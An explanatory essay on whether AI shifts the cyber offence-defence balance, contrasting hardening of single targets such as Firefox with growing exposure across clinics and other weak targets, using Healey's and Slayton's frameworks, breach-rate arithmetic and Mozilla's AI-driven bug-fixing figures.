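# Harder individual targets and growing total exposure when AI is used in cybersecurity

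## Units in which cyber attack and defence are compared

Software makers use AI models to find flaws in their own code before anyone exploits them, and intruders use similar models to find flaws in other people's code. Researchers and governments disagree about which side gains more, partly because they measure different things.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with the usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025. AI models had found most of them, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Small American health providers, by contrast, reported antiquated systems with many weak points and said they could not adopt even multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. They included rural hospitals, free clinics and small practices interviewed for *On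 the Edge* (2025), a report by the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry advisory body. Across healthcare, 14 percent of organisations say that their IT security teams are fully staffed. TechTarget reported that many of the people interviewed struggled to put security spending ahead of direct patient care.

A clinic may run both a modern browser and an old appointment system that no vendor maintains any more, and an intruder can come in through either. AI has made the browser much harder to attack once somebody installs the update, but the appointment system gets no fixes. The clinic is therefore roughly as exposed as before, or more exposed if intruders now have better tools. Whether defence has gained depends on whether the comparison covers the browser, the clinic, or all browsers and clinics together.

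### Flaws, exploits and fixes

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in a program, in its settings or in the way people run it. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, usually a piece of code. A single flaw may not be enough to take over a computer. Firefox, for example, runs the content of each website in a sandbox, an isolated process with limited access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the part of the browser that runs web-page code controls only that process, and needs at least one more flaw to get out. Mozilla judges whether a bug is serious from the way the program crashes, and does not usually build an exploit to test whether the bug would work in an attack. The number of bugs fixed is therefore a poor guide to the number of break-ins prevented.

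A patch is a corrected version of the faulty code. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a slightly narrower entry, *zero day attack*, which covers only previously unknown flaws. Once the maker publishes a patch, the flaw becomes an n-day, which is publicly known and fixable but still open on every system that has not installed the patch. The patch also helps attackers, who can study what changed and work back to the flaw. Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix ships, to protect people who are slow to update. The patch gap is the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given system. It can last minutes on a phone that updates itself, and it may never close on a machine that nobody maintains.

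NIST's entry *attack surface* defines a system's attack surface as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Examples include login pages, open network ports and inboxes that accept attachments. The aggregate attack surface is the total of these points across all systems. Exposure measures the weaknesses that attackers can reach and that remain unfixed at a given time. If a company opens ten well-built login pages, its attack surface grows, but this may add nothing to its exposure. Ignoring a patch increases exposure even when the company opens nothing new.

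Hardening means lowering the chance that a given attack on a given target succeeds, or increasing the resources an attacker needs to succeed. The target may be a program, a network or an organisation. Mozilla's fixes are examples of hardening, as is the sandbox, which still obstructs an attacker who finds a flaw that Mozilla missed. Hardening applies to one target, whereas exposure can be counted for one target or for the whole ecosystem, which consists of all connected systems and the people and organisations that run, supply and attack them.

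### What "offense-defense balance" means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the offence-defence balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. The phrase comes from military studies, where it refers to how much each side must invest to win (Murphy and Stone, 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*). If building a fortress takes less investment than storming it, the balance favours defence. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to cybersecurity in 2019 and examined what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. Murphy and Stone add that such results assume the defender does invest. If an attacker spends something and a defender spends nothing, the attacker gains the advantage whatever the technology. Many small clinics are close to this situation.

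Scholars also disagree about which advantage they mean. Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, lists concepts in use at the time. Some writers compare the costs of attack and defence, others compare efficacy, meaning what each side gains per unit of effort, and others ask whether the side that moves first wins. These measures can differ for the same attack, which may be expensive, yield a high return on effort and offer no special advantage for striking early. Given these differences, it is unsurprising that *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review of this literature, finds that scholars lean towards offence but have not reached a consensus. The review leaves that dispute open and considers only which way AI might shift the current balance, but this narrower question also requires specifying which advantage is meant.

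### Healey's five frameworks

In December 2021, Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, proposed five frameworks for sorting claims about cyber attack and defence. He was responding to a flaw in log4j, a free component that records events inside a vast number of programs written in Java. The flaw affected hundreds of millions of devices, and criminals and several states were already exploiting it. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) orders the frameworks from narrowest to widest. Each has its own unit of analysis, which is the subject of the claims it covers.

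| Framework | What it compares | Scale | Log4j seen in this framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | A specific system against a threat | One-to-one, or one-to-few | Patching the flaw on a single system |
| Dyadic-actor | A specific attacker against a specific defender | One-to-one | Russian military intelligence trying to use the flaw in a particular disruption |
| Operational | Adversaries' activities on networks | One-to-one, or one-to-few | US Cyber Command trying to stop that operation |
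| Strategic | One state's campaigns against another state | One-to-one | The disruption as part of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, or in place of one |
| Systemwide | All attackers and all defenders in cyberspace | One-to-multitude, multitude-to-multitude, one-to-all | The global push to patch tens of millions of systems |

The asset framework is the original one in computer security and dates from the Ware Report of 1970, the field's founding document. It concerns how well one computer, network or piece of software would withstand attack. The dyadic-actor framework adds a specific attacker. When the Russian military hackers known as Sandworm disrupted the control centre of a Ukrainian electricity company, the pair was Sandworm and that company, and Healey stresses that it was not Russia and Ukraine. States as such appear only in the strategic framework.

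The operational framework covers the continuous contest between rival military and intelligence services, often on networks that belong to neither side. The advantage may go to whichever side is more persistent, and an observer can hardly tell attack from defence, since both sides break into machines to see what the other is doing. Attack and defence are easier to tell apart in the asset and systemwide frameworks. Mozilla's engineers and a ransomware gang (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment) may use the same model to search the same code, but the engineers fix flaws that the gang would exploit.

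The same event can count as a success for defenders in one framework and a failure in another. A bank that patched Log4j within a day succeeded in the asset framework, even though the worldwide effort to patch it was overwhelming defenders.

### Slayton's case for comparing pairs

Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University, had argued four years earlier that only narrow comparisons make sense. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, was answering a belief then widespread among policymakers, that cyberspace favours the attacker. Slayton's policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) gives the definition in words. Write V for the value of an operation to one side and C for its cost, with A for the attacker and D for the defender. The balance is then the comparison of

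V(A) − C(A) with V(D) − C(D).

All four terms depend on who the parties are and what they want. A stolen design can be worth a great deal to one government and nothing to another. Costs vary as much, because they depend on how complex each side's goal is and how skilfully each organisation manages complex technology. Slayton therefore concludes that the balance is "a dyadic, not systemic, variable", meaning that it exists between two adversaries and not in cyberspace at large.

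Slayton's argument about skill starts with a case that favours the attacker, in which both sides search for flaws scattered at random through a system, one to exploit them and the other to patch them. The bigger the system, the more flaws it contains, and the less likely the defender is to find every one before the attacker finds one. But the defender is an organisation and can improve its odds. It can check for common errors before release, it has complete access to its own system while the attacker sees only part, and it can scan and update continually. Slayton judged that most failures of cyber defence up to then had been failures of management.

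This part of the theory applies directly to AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for the most advanced models, repeats Slayton's point that the costs of creating and managing organisational capability fall unevenly on different actors. It adds that the balance shifts if such models cut the attacker's costs faster than the defender's. Mozilla could add a new model to a working system for sorting bugs, fixing them and shipping the fixes, and more than a hundred people contributed code. The same model may hardly change C(D) for a clinic with no security staff.

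Slayton's evidence was Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that sabotaged machinery in Iran's nuclear enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. The attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions, so on costs alone the defence was ahead by roughly a factor of ten. Much of the attackers' spending went on intelligence, because the settings that control pressure in a centrifuge are known to engineers and generally not stored on a computer that a hacker can reach. Yet each side appeared to value Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, far more than either spent. Slayton judges Stuxnet relatively ineffective because it set the programme back by less than three months, but at that valuation three months is worth $2.5 billion, well above what the attackers are likely to have spent. Comparing costs alone can therefore give a quite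 different impression of an operation from comparing value minus cost.

Brandon Valeriano, a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, criticised the choice of Stuxnet as a case. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, called it a likely outlier and wanted databases of many incidents. Slayton replied that scholars study Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis because they were influential, whether or not they were typical, and that writers on both sides of the dispute had already used Stuxnet as proof. Databases would also be incomplete, because many victims keep quiet and successful intruders seldom reveal the dead ends that added to their costs. An organiser of a defence exercise run by the US National Security Agency told Slayton that the exercise did not record how many attempts a successful breach took. The reply is a persuasive defence of studying Stuxnet,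 but Slayton also concedes that this one case took laborious work and yielded only order-of-magnitude estimates. Assessing the whole ecosystem one pair of adversaries at a time therefore looks unpromising.

### Attacks on many victims at once

Healey objects that research on pairs, usually of military or intelligence forces engaged in sabotage or coercion, often draws broad conclusions about cyberspace from a small share of incidents. One of the most complete datasets in international relations held 267 incidents from a decade, while a leading computer security database covered nearly 30,000 confirmed incidents and 5,258 breaches in a single year. Healey compares generalising from Stuxnet to studying the world's car industry through Rolls-Royce. Stuxnet was an expensive, precise worm built for one plant, whereas most victims face cheap attacks that were not designed for them.

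Comparing an attacker with one victim at a time can make defence look stronger than it is, however many pairs are studied. Suppose that an exploit costs $1 million to develop and $50 to use on each victim, and that a victim yields $500 on average. Attacking only one victim would make no sense, since the attacker would spend $1,000,050 to gain $500. Attacking 10,000 victims would cost $1.5 million and bring in $5 million, so the campaign is profitable even though every pair, examined alone, favours defence. One can correct the pairwise calculation by assigning each victim only a share of the development cost, here $100. But that share depends on how many other victims run the same software, which a study of a single pair does not measure.

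Healey's objection leaves part of Slayton's warning intact. Slayton complained in the policy brief that belief in the attacker's dominance rested on no clear concept and no measurement, and Healey concedes that some of the literature on systemwide advantage is conventional wisdom. Healey also agrees that the useful question is under what conditions one side has the advantage. They disagree over whether "all of cyberspace" can be one of those conditions. The security technologist Bruce Schneier shows how a person can accept both positions. In *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations* (2017), he holds that attack is easier than defence on the internet in general, but that the two are more evenly matched when governments attack. He recommends Slayton's article for explaining the second point.

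Healey proposed testing the systemwide claim by measuring trends in how far attackers can spread one investment over many attacks, how much surplus profit cybercrime yields, how hard it is to hide compared with detecting and ejecting an intruder, and how hard it is to patch flaws compared with exploiting them. The direction of these trends matters more than their precise values, but even direction can be hard to interpret. In 2021, Healey suggested that attackers may be advancing if more zero-days turn up in real attacks and last longer. In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, Healey and Jain (2025) list a growing number of zero-days, at higher prices, among the signs that defenders are winning, reasoning that quick patching forces attackers to give up old, cheap flaws. Both interpretations make sense, so a systemwide claim needs several measures that agree, not just a count of zero-days.

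### One asset or everyone

The choice between the asset and systemwide frameworks matters most when assessing how AI affects security. The operational and strategic frameworks compare one service or state with another, so they don't cover targets such as a browser or a clinic. The dyadic-actor framework explains why a given attacker does or does not pursue a given target. The evidence that AI helps defenders comes largely from individual assets, such as a program tested or a network attacked under observation, while governments and insurers are interested in claims about everyone.

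It is tempting to generalise from individual organisations to everyone because so much of the data covers individual organisations. According to Healey and Jain, most security metrics reveal more about how individual organisations are doing than about how everyone is doing. Companies collect them to decide which products to buy. Aspen Digital, a policy programme that works on national metrics for cybersecurity, makes the same complaint. The markets are similarly skewed. In a 2021 article, Healey put the world market for application security and vulnerability management, both of which belong to the asset framework, at about $17.5 billion. He put the market for cyber reinsurance, where reinsurers have to consider everyone failing at once, at about $5 billion.

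Organisations with good data are also atypical. Healey and Jain use an existing phrase, the "security one percent", for defenders with the staff, technology and support to run a robust programme. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects AI-driven defence to benefit mainly this group and those protected by big AI companies and platforms. Medical devices, legacy hospital hardware, home routers and baby monitors lack that protection. If this is right, even a careful study of well-run assets will overstate how much AI has helped the ecosystem. Conversely, a rise in breaches worldwide does not show that Mozilla's fixes failed, since the breaches may have happened elsewhere.

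### Weights and dates

The systemwide framework still needs a rule for weighting unlike cases when they are added together. Rick Howard, a cybersecurity veteran whom Healey and Jain consulted, would say defenders were winning if the yearly probability of a material cyber event fell for any organisation. Averaging that probability over organisations gives a village clinic the same weight as a global bank, whereas counting money lost gives the bank nearly all the weight. Healey and Jain also list records stolen, harm to national security, and deaths, for which they could find no solid overall figures. Different rules can give conflicting results for the same year. In 2024, the number of ransomware victims was at or near a record, while the gangs' total revenue fell by 35 percent.

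Even a simple count of incidents depends on the unit chosen. In the SolarWinds affair, Russian intruders tampered with an update to network-management software that many companies and agencies used. Healey asks whether that was one campaign, 110 organisations actively entered, or 18,000 with a backdoor installed. A dataset's totals will differ greatly depending on which figure it uses. Slayton's insistence on value also applies here, in a different form. Between one attacker and one defender, each side's aims determine what success is worth. Across the ecosystem, no single party's aims can settle this, so anyone adding up the harm has to decide how many dollars of fraud equal a closed emergency room.

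The comparison also depends on when it is made. Research that Healey cites found that attackers have a solid advantage before a patch is available. Defenders take the lead as they install it, but attackers regain the long-term advantage when patching slows and the remaining systems stay vulnerable. Measurements taken one month and three years after the patch can therefore give opposite results for the same flaw.

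AI may stretch this pattern over decades. In a 2026 article, Healey predicts a period in which models uncover tens of thousands of flaws and defenders struggle to patch them. A second period, which Healey calls speculative, may follow, in which people have found and fixed the old flaws and software is sounder. A forecast that AI will eventually favour defence is therefore compatible with several bad years first, which a clinic would have to get through with its existing systems.

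## How targets can get safer while breaches rise

Simple arithmetic connects the security of single targets with the number of breaches everywhere. Sort all organisations into groups whose members run roughly the same risk. For each group g, let n(g) be the number of organisations in it, p(g) the chance that one of them suffers a breach in a given year, and L(g) the average loss from a breach. Adding over all groups gives

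expected breaches = Σ n(g) × p(g)

expected loss = Σ n(g) × p(g) × L(g)

These are accounting identities, so they hold whatever causes the breaches. The first counts organisations that suffer at least one breach in the year. It counts all breaches, including repeats, if p(g) is instead the average number of breaches per organisation.

Hardening lowers p(g), the chance of breach, for the group that does it. Total breaches can still rise because p(g) goes up in another group, because there are more organisations, or because a larger share of them belongs to a risky group. An analyst can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time. Growing every group by the same percentage, at the old chances of breach, gives the effect of having more organisations. Changing the groups to their actual new sizes then gives the effect of the shift between groups, and putting in the new chances of breach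 gives the effect of changed breach rates.

### More breaches, smaller losses

In this invented example, 100 large firms harden their systems, and each firm's yearly chance of a breach drops from 20 to 5 percent. Meanwhile, the long tail of small, poor or neglected organisations with little security staff grows from 10,000 to 13,000, and each organisation's yearly chance of a breach rises from 1 to 2 percent.

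| Group | Organisations | Chance of breach | Breaches | Loss per breach | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened firms, before | 100 | 20% | 20 | $50m | $1,000m |
| Hardened firms, after | 100 | 5% | 5 | $50m | $250m |
| Long tail, before | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | $0.2m | $20m |
| Long tail, after | 13,000 | 2% | 260 | $0.2m | $52m |
| Everyone, before | 10,100 | 1.2% | 120 | | $1,020m |
| Everyone, after | 13,100 | 2.0% | 265 | | $302m |

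Breaches more than double while total loss falls by 70 percent. Security is therefore worse if every organisation counts equally, but much better if measured by dollars lost. The second conclusion assumes that a breach at a large firm costs 250 times as much as one in the long tail. If it cost less than about eleven times as much, total loss would have risen too. Dollars are also a poor measure of the harm to each victim, since a $200,000 loss may close a clinic while a bank can absorb $50 million.

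Most of the 145 extra breaches come from changes in breach rates. Growth at the old average rate adds 36. The shift in mix subtracts 6, because the newcomers all join the long tail, where the rate was already lower. The new rates then add 115, with 130 more breaches in the long tail and 15 fewer among the hardened firms. These figures depend somewhat on the order of the steps, because 30 of the extra breaches happened only because 3,000 newcomers arrived and the long-tail rate doubled. An analyst who applied the new rates first would attribute those 30 to growth.

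The choice of groups matters even more. Suppose the original 10,000 small organisations still had a 1 percent chance of a breach and the 3,000 newcomers had a 5.3 percent chance. The long tail's overall rate would still rise from 1 to 2 percent, but no existing organisation would have become less safe. A coarse grouping can make a change of membership look like deteriorating security, and a finer grouping can reveal the difference.

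Real firms show a similar divergence. Healey and Jain cite data from Cyentia, a security research company, in which the largest companies had become a third less likely to have an incident than in 2008, while small businesses had become twice as likely to have one. Reported incidents multiplied over the same period.

### Every group safer, the average worse

The average chance of a breach can rise even if security improves for every type of target. In another invented case, the chance of a breach falls from 1 to 0.5 percent for strong targets and from 10 to 8 percent for weak ones. The number of strong targets stays at 1,000, but the number of weak targets grows from 1,000 to 4,000. Breaches rise from 110 (10 strong and 100 weak) to 325 (5 strong and 320 weak), and the average chance rises from 5.5 percent (110 out of 2,000) to 6.5 percent (325 out of 5,000).

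Growth in the number of targets explains why total breaches rose, but not why the average breach rate rose, because the average already accounts for that growth. The average rose because weak targets went from half of all targets to four-fifths. At the old breach rates, that shift alone would have raised the average from 5.5 to 8.2 percent. Better security lowered it by 1.7 points, to 6.5 percent. To hold the average at 5.5 percent, the breach rate among weak targets would have had to fall to 6.75 percent. To hold total breaches at 110, it would have had to fall to about 2.6 percent, roughly a quarter of its old level, because there are now four times as many weak targets.

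This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The political scientist Eric Jardine applies it to security in *Sometimes Three Rights Really Do Make a Wrong* (2017), and introduces it with a well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78 percent of cases and a less invasive operation in 83 percent. Yet open surgery did better on both small stones (93 percent to 87) and large ones (73 percent to 69). Surgeons had used it mainly on large stones, which are harder to treat, so its overall figure came mostly from difficult cases.

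Another of Jardine's cases, like the security example, concerns change over time. In 1983 an American commission on schools pointed to falling scores on the SAT, the university entrance test, and sweeping reforms followed. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories later found that scores had risen modestly among students at the top, middle and bottom of their school classes. The average had fallen because more of the weaker students were taking the test.

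Jardine argues that the same thing can happen in cybersecurity only if targets fall into distinct groups, some groups are easier to breach than others, and the weakest group grows fastest. The groups Jardine proposes are savvy users, naive users and connected devices such as cameras and household appliances. Jardine estimates that from 2008 to 2017 the number of savvy users grew by 34 percent, naive users by 310 percent and devices by 1,631 percent. Jardine then invented breach rates for the three groups, let them drift downwards and ran the simulation 1,000 times. Between the first seven simulated years (1990 to 1996) and the last seven (2011 to 2017), the share of savvy users hacked each quarter fell from 44 to 35 percent, and the share of naive users fell from 59 to 50 percent. The share of devices, which enter the simulation in 2008, fell by 2 points. The share of all targets hacked still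 rose from 45 to 61 percent.

The simulation assumes that each group gets safer, so it shows only that the average can worsen while every group improves. Finding out whether this is happening would require measured rates for each group, and Jardine concludes that nobody really knows. Jardine also takes the paradox as a reason to be wary of drastic reform, which is more doubtful. A kidney patient who knows the size of the stone should go by the figures for that size, and a firm that wants to know whether its own defences have improved should likewise go by the figures for its group. But a government dealing with 325 breaches, up from 110, faces a real increase, and it may be able to change the mix of groups, for instance by keeping insecure devices off the market.

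### Dividing cybercrime by the size of the internet

Criminologists compare murders per 100,000 people because a bigger city will have more murders even if it is no more dangerous. The same reasoning suggests dividing cybercrime by the size of the internet. This adjusts for growth in the number of targets, but the overall rate can still change either because the rates for particular kinds of target change or because the mix of targets does.

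Payment fraud is easy to compare with the activity it targets, because both are measured in money. It doubled between 2012 and 2019 but fell slightly as a share of the value of all payments, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a summary by researchers who had estimated the costs of cybercrime in both years. A given payment had therefore become slightly safer, even though total fraud had risen. Richard Clayton, who presented the study, said on a slide that card sales had grown even more than fraud, "so we're winning". Schneier reproduces the slide in *The Cost of Cybercrime*.

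The most ambitious attempt, Jardine's *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* (2015), covers far more than payments. Jardine took 13 measures of insecurity, mostly for 2008 to 2014, including software flaws, hijacked computers, attacks from websites and the cost of data breaches. He adjusted each for the internet's size by dividing it by several measures, such as users, websites, data traffic, Google searches and the internet's contribution to economic output. In six cases the raw figure got worse while the adjusted figure improved. In another six both improved, and the adjusted figure usually improved faster. In the last case both got worse, but the adjusted figure worsened more slowly. New software flaws, for example, rose by 18 percent, from 5,562 to 6,549 a year, but fell by 37 percent per million internet users. Jardine concluded that cyberspace was much safer than people thought.

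Several of these results depend on the choice of denominator. Over the period, the number of users nearly doubled, while the number of websites grew more than fivefold. Newly discovered zero-days therefore rose per user but fell per website. Jardine preferred the per-website measure, arguing that websites run on a growing range of software, and counted zero-days among the six reversals. Browser flaws also rose slightly per user, but Jardine counted them as a reversal because they fell by 16 percent per Google search.

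The trend also depends on the starting year. Recorded web-based attacks rose from about 24 million in 2008 to 1.4 billion in 2014, a more than thirtyfold increase per user. Jardine acknowledges this rise but classes attacks as an improving measure by counting from 2012, when the rate per user began to fall.

Another problem is that all six measures of cost are averages. The average cost per stolen record, for example, was $202 in 2008 and $201 in 2013. Dividing it by the size of the internet economy makes it fall by about 15 percent, but an average cost per record doesn't need correcting for growth. In the terms of the identity, Jardine divided L(g) by the size of the economy, but the figure that grows with the economy is the total loss, n(g) × p(g) × L(g). Jardine would need that total to show that the internet's benefits are growing faster than the damage, which is Jardine's actual point.

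Dividing by the number of users raises a different problem for software flaws. If a program has ten flaws and its users double, each user still runs a program with ten flaws. Jardine would have preferred to divide by the number of programs in use, but nobody knows that number. The best evidence in the study is probably the count of hijacked computers, since it measures successful attacks and makes sense to divide by the number of computers or their users. That count fell by 80 percent, and by 89 percent per user, so this improvement does not depend on the division.

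In the later paper *Mind the denominator*, Jardine (2018) recommends also adjusting counts for sensor density and the number of staff who work on reducing risk. A security company that installs more sensors will record more attacks even if attackers do nothing new. Jardine adds that such corrections cannot fix a bad measure.

The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*, a report on statistics for American cyber policy, supports the principle but proposes applying it to harm. Counts of known flaws are as ambiguous as counts of zero-days, since they rise both when people write worse software and when they search it more thoroughly. Mozilla's surge of fixes would look like a decline in software quality. The report also questions whether one denominator can work for every measure. It suggests measuring fraud against individuals relative to population, and ransom payments by businesses relative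 to economic output.

Harm is hard to add up, however. Estimates of global cybercrime losses in 2022 range from about $5 billion, which counts only reported incidents, to more than $8 trillion. This uncertainty is a much bigger problem than the choice between dividing by users and dividing by websites.

### Rare disasters

Dan Geer, a security researcher, raised a different objection soon after Jardine's first study appeared. Geer (2015) accepted that counts without a denominator mislead, and called the division "correct in spirit". But Geer argued that the proper denominator is the number of things that could have gone wrong, which nobody can count in a system as interconnected as the internet. Geer also argued that losses follow a power law, in which a few extreme events can outweigh all the ordinary ones. We may then learn little from years of falling rates, because most of the harm comes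 in the rare bad year.

Geer's example is the Nimda virus of September 2001, which spread by five methods at once and left a back door in the machines it infected. An older virus, still available online, made modems dial the American emergency number repeatedly. If somebody had sent it through Nimda's back doors, Geer argues, the emergency service could have failed across the country by the next morning. This didn't happen, so no count of incidents includes it, but he attributes that to luck rather than good defence.

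Geer gives no loss data to support the power law. The Atlantic Council describes one relevant dataset of 25 cyber catastrophes that each cost at least $800 million. The average cost was $14.8 billion and the highest was $66 billion. The dataset omits SolarWinds, for which one analysis put the cost of the clean-up alone at up to $100 billion. If a single disputed case can be larger than any of the 25 events, a trend in total losses over a few years is weak evidence in either direction.

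The identity still holds in such a world, but it gives only an average. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of a breach each year. If their breaches are independent, there will be about ten in most years. If they all rely on one supplier that fails once a century, and its failure causes a breach at every firm, there will be 99 years with no breaches and one year with 1,000. The expected number is ten a year in both cases. Someone who watched the second group for a decade would probably see no breaches and conclude that the firms were perfectly secure.

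### What the sum leaves out

The examples treat each group's chance of a breach as independent of what other groups do. But attackers choose their targets, and Jardine warned in 2015 that heavy security spending by large firms could push criminals towards smaller ones. Breaches also spread between organisations, so one firm's hardening may protect its customers. These effects appear in the sum only after they have changed p(g), so the sum cannot be used to predict them.

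A larger attack surface also doesn't necessarily mean more harm. If attackers can break into a company's connected light bulbs, the company's losses rise only if the attackers can do damage from there. The damage may also fall on somebody else. To show how weak such devices are, Jardine gives the example of the Mirai malware, which took over video recorders and baby monitors in 2016 and used them to knock Netflix offline. The owners of the baby monitors lost little or nothing, so L(g) has to include harm to outsiders, or the sum would show many breaches and almost no loss.

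## How AI hardens a well-defended target

AI now helps organisations fix flaws before anyone exploits them and catch intruders who get in anyway, both of which lower the chance of a breach. Firefox is the best publicly documented example of fixing flaws this way, because Mozilla has described how its engineers search the code and how many fixes they have shipped.

### From a suspicion to a fix

Mozilla's engineers first gave high-risk code to older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and asked them to find flaws. According to Mozilla, the models raised too many false alarms for the method to work at scale. Anyone can produce a plausible but wrong bug report in seconds, while the software's maintainers need much longer to show that it is wrong.

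The current method makes the model demonstrate each flaw. Mozilla runs the model inside a harness, a program that lets it write test cases and run them against the browser. The work then goes as follows:

1. Engineers pick a file or function, partly by judgement and partly from automated signals, and start a job on a temporary virtual machine. The core instruction is that this code contains a bug, which the model should find and demonstrate.
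2. The model reads the code and proposes something that could go wrong.
3. It builds a test and runs it. A tool called AddressSanitizer reports illegal uses of memory, such as a "use-after-free", in which a program goes on using memory that it has already released. The harness discards suspicions that no test can reproduce.
4. Mozilla's staff remove duplicates and rate what is left. A bug that ordinary browsing can trigger rates as high severity, one that needs unusual steps from the victim as moderate, and a harmless crash as low.
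5. Engineers write and review a fix, test it and ship it in an update.

One bug that Mozilla made public was in how Firefox lays out tables on web pages. Firefox stored a layout number in a 16-bit field, which can't hold a value above 65,535, and normally reduced larger values to fit. The model found that a special setting for table cells, combined with more than 65,535 rows, bypassed this limit and made the field overflow. Fuzzing, which tests a program with large amounts of automatically generated input, had missed the bug for years. A fuzzer would have had to generate both the setting and a table that large, whereas anyone looking for the limit can see it in the code.

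Mozilla also uses the harness to look for ways out of the sandbox, which fuzzers are bad at finding. The model is allowed to rewrite the part of Firefox that runs inside the sandbox, which puts it in the position of an attacker who has already taken over that part.

The harness's logs also contain many failed attempts to escape the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Outside researchers had escaped this way in earlier years, and Mozilla responded by freezing the prototypes by default instead of fixing each case separately. The frozen prototypes blocked the attempts in the logs. This kind of hardening also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, but a count of fixed bugs does not include it.

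### Firefox's results in 2026

The campaign began in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Firefox 148 fixed all 22. Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150, released in April, included fixes for 271 flaws found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Of these, 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

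The difference between the two models explains only part of the rise from 22 to 271. After the first batch, Mozilla built its own harness, tuned it with Opus 4.6 and ran it on many machines at once, so Mythos Preview started with a working system and could examine far more of the code. Mozilla credits both the better models and the better technique for the increase.

The 271 made up most of April's 423 fixes. Another 41 were for bugs that outsiders had reported, and Mozilla had found the remaining 111 in other ways. Mozilla says about a third of those 111 came from older techniques such as fuzzing, and the rest from AI models. AI models therefore found about 345 of the 423, or four in five, even if none of the outsiders used AI.

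Antipov's *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (2026) reports that Mozilla shipped more than seven times as many security fixes between February and October as in the same period of 2025. Firefox 158 fixed 77 flaws (eSecurity Planet, *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). Firefox 159, released at the end of October, fixed 167, of which 108 were high severity, 52 moderate and 7 low (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). Together, the two releases contain 244 fixes, many times the usual monthly total in 2025.

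Comparing these figures with the spring's requires care because Mozilla has changed how it reports bugs. For Firefox 150, it grouped 316 bugs under three CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers that the industry gives to known flaws. It now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, so the number of catalogue entries would have jumped even if the number of bugs had stayed the same. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, add that CVE counts are an unreliable measure of security because companies need not assign identifiers to flaws they find themselves.

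Firefox has a large and experienced security team, so its results may not apply to other software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested fully automatic systems on a range of open-source programs in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in the programs, so they knew how many there were to find, which Mozilla cannot know for Firefox. The finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws, about four-fifths, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

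Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos Preview to search widely used software, has found thousands of flaws. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin warns against treating all of these as proof of the model's skill. No one had seriously searched most of the programs before, so an earlier model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had tried it.

### Why a thorough search helps the defender

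Security depends on which flaws an attacker can still use. Suppose a program contains V flaws. The attacker finds a share a of them, and the defender independently finds and fixes a share d. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so on average the attacker keeps

V × a × (1 − d).

If both sides search equally well, a and d are the same. The table gives the result for a program with 1,000 flaws.

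| Share each side finds | Attacker finds | Defender has fixed | Attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 95% | 950 | 902.5 | 47.5 |
| 99% | 990 | 980.1 | 9.9 |

When each side finds 5 percent of the flaws, the defender has missed almost everything the attacker finds, so better tools for both sides mostly add to the attacker's stock of unfixed flaws. That stock peaks when each side finds half the flaws. Beyond that point, the defender has already fixed more and more of what the attacker finds, so the stock shrinks even as the attacker's tools improve.

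Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 study found that growing investment by both sides favours attack while it is low and defence once it is high, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. Chauvin applies similar reasoning to AI, calling the low end "sparse" sampling and the high end "dense" sampling. Before AI, skilled people were so scarce that attackers and defenders each examined a small part of the world's code and seldom found the same flaw. Fuzzing did little to change this, because it takes a lot of labour to set up and reaches some code poorly. AI models are easy to point at almost any program, which could make dense sampling normal for the first time.

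In a related argument, Mozilla says that Firefox's attackers could spend months of expert labour finding one flaw, while its defenders had to cover the whole browser with automated tools that missed flaws experts could find. If such tools can find whatever an expert can, the attackers' months of labour become much less valuable.

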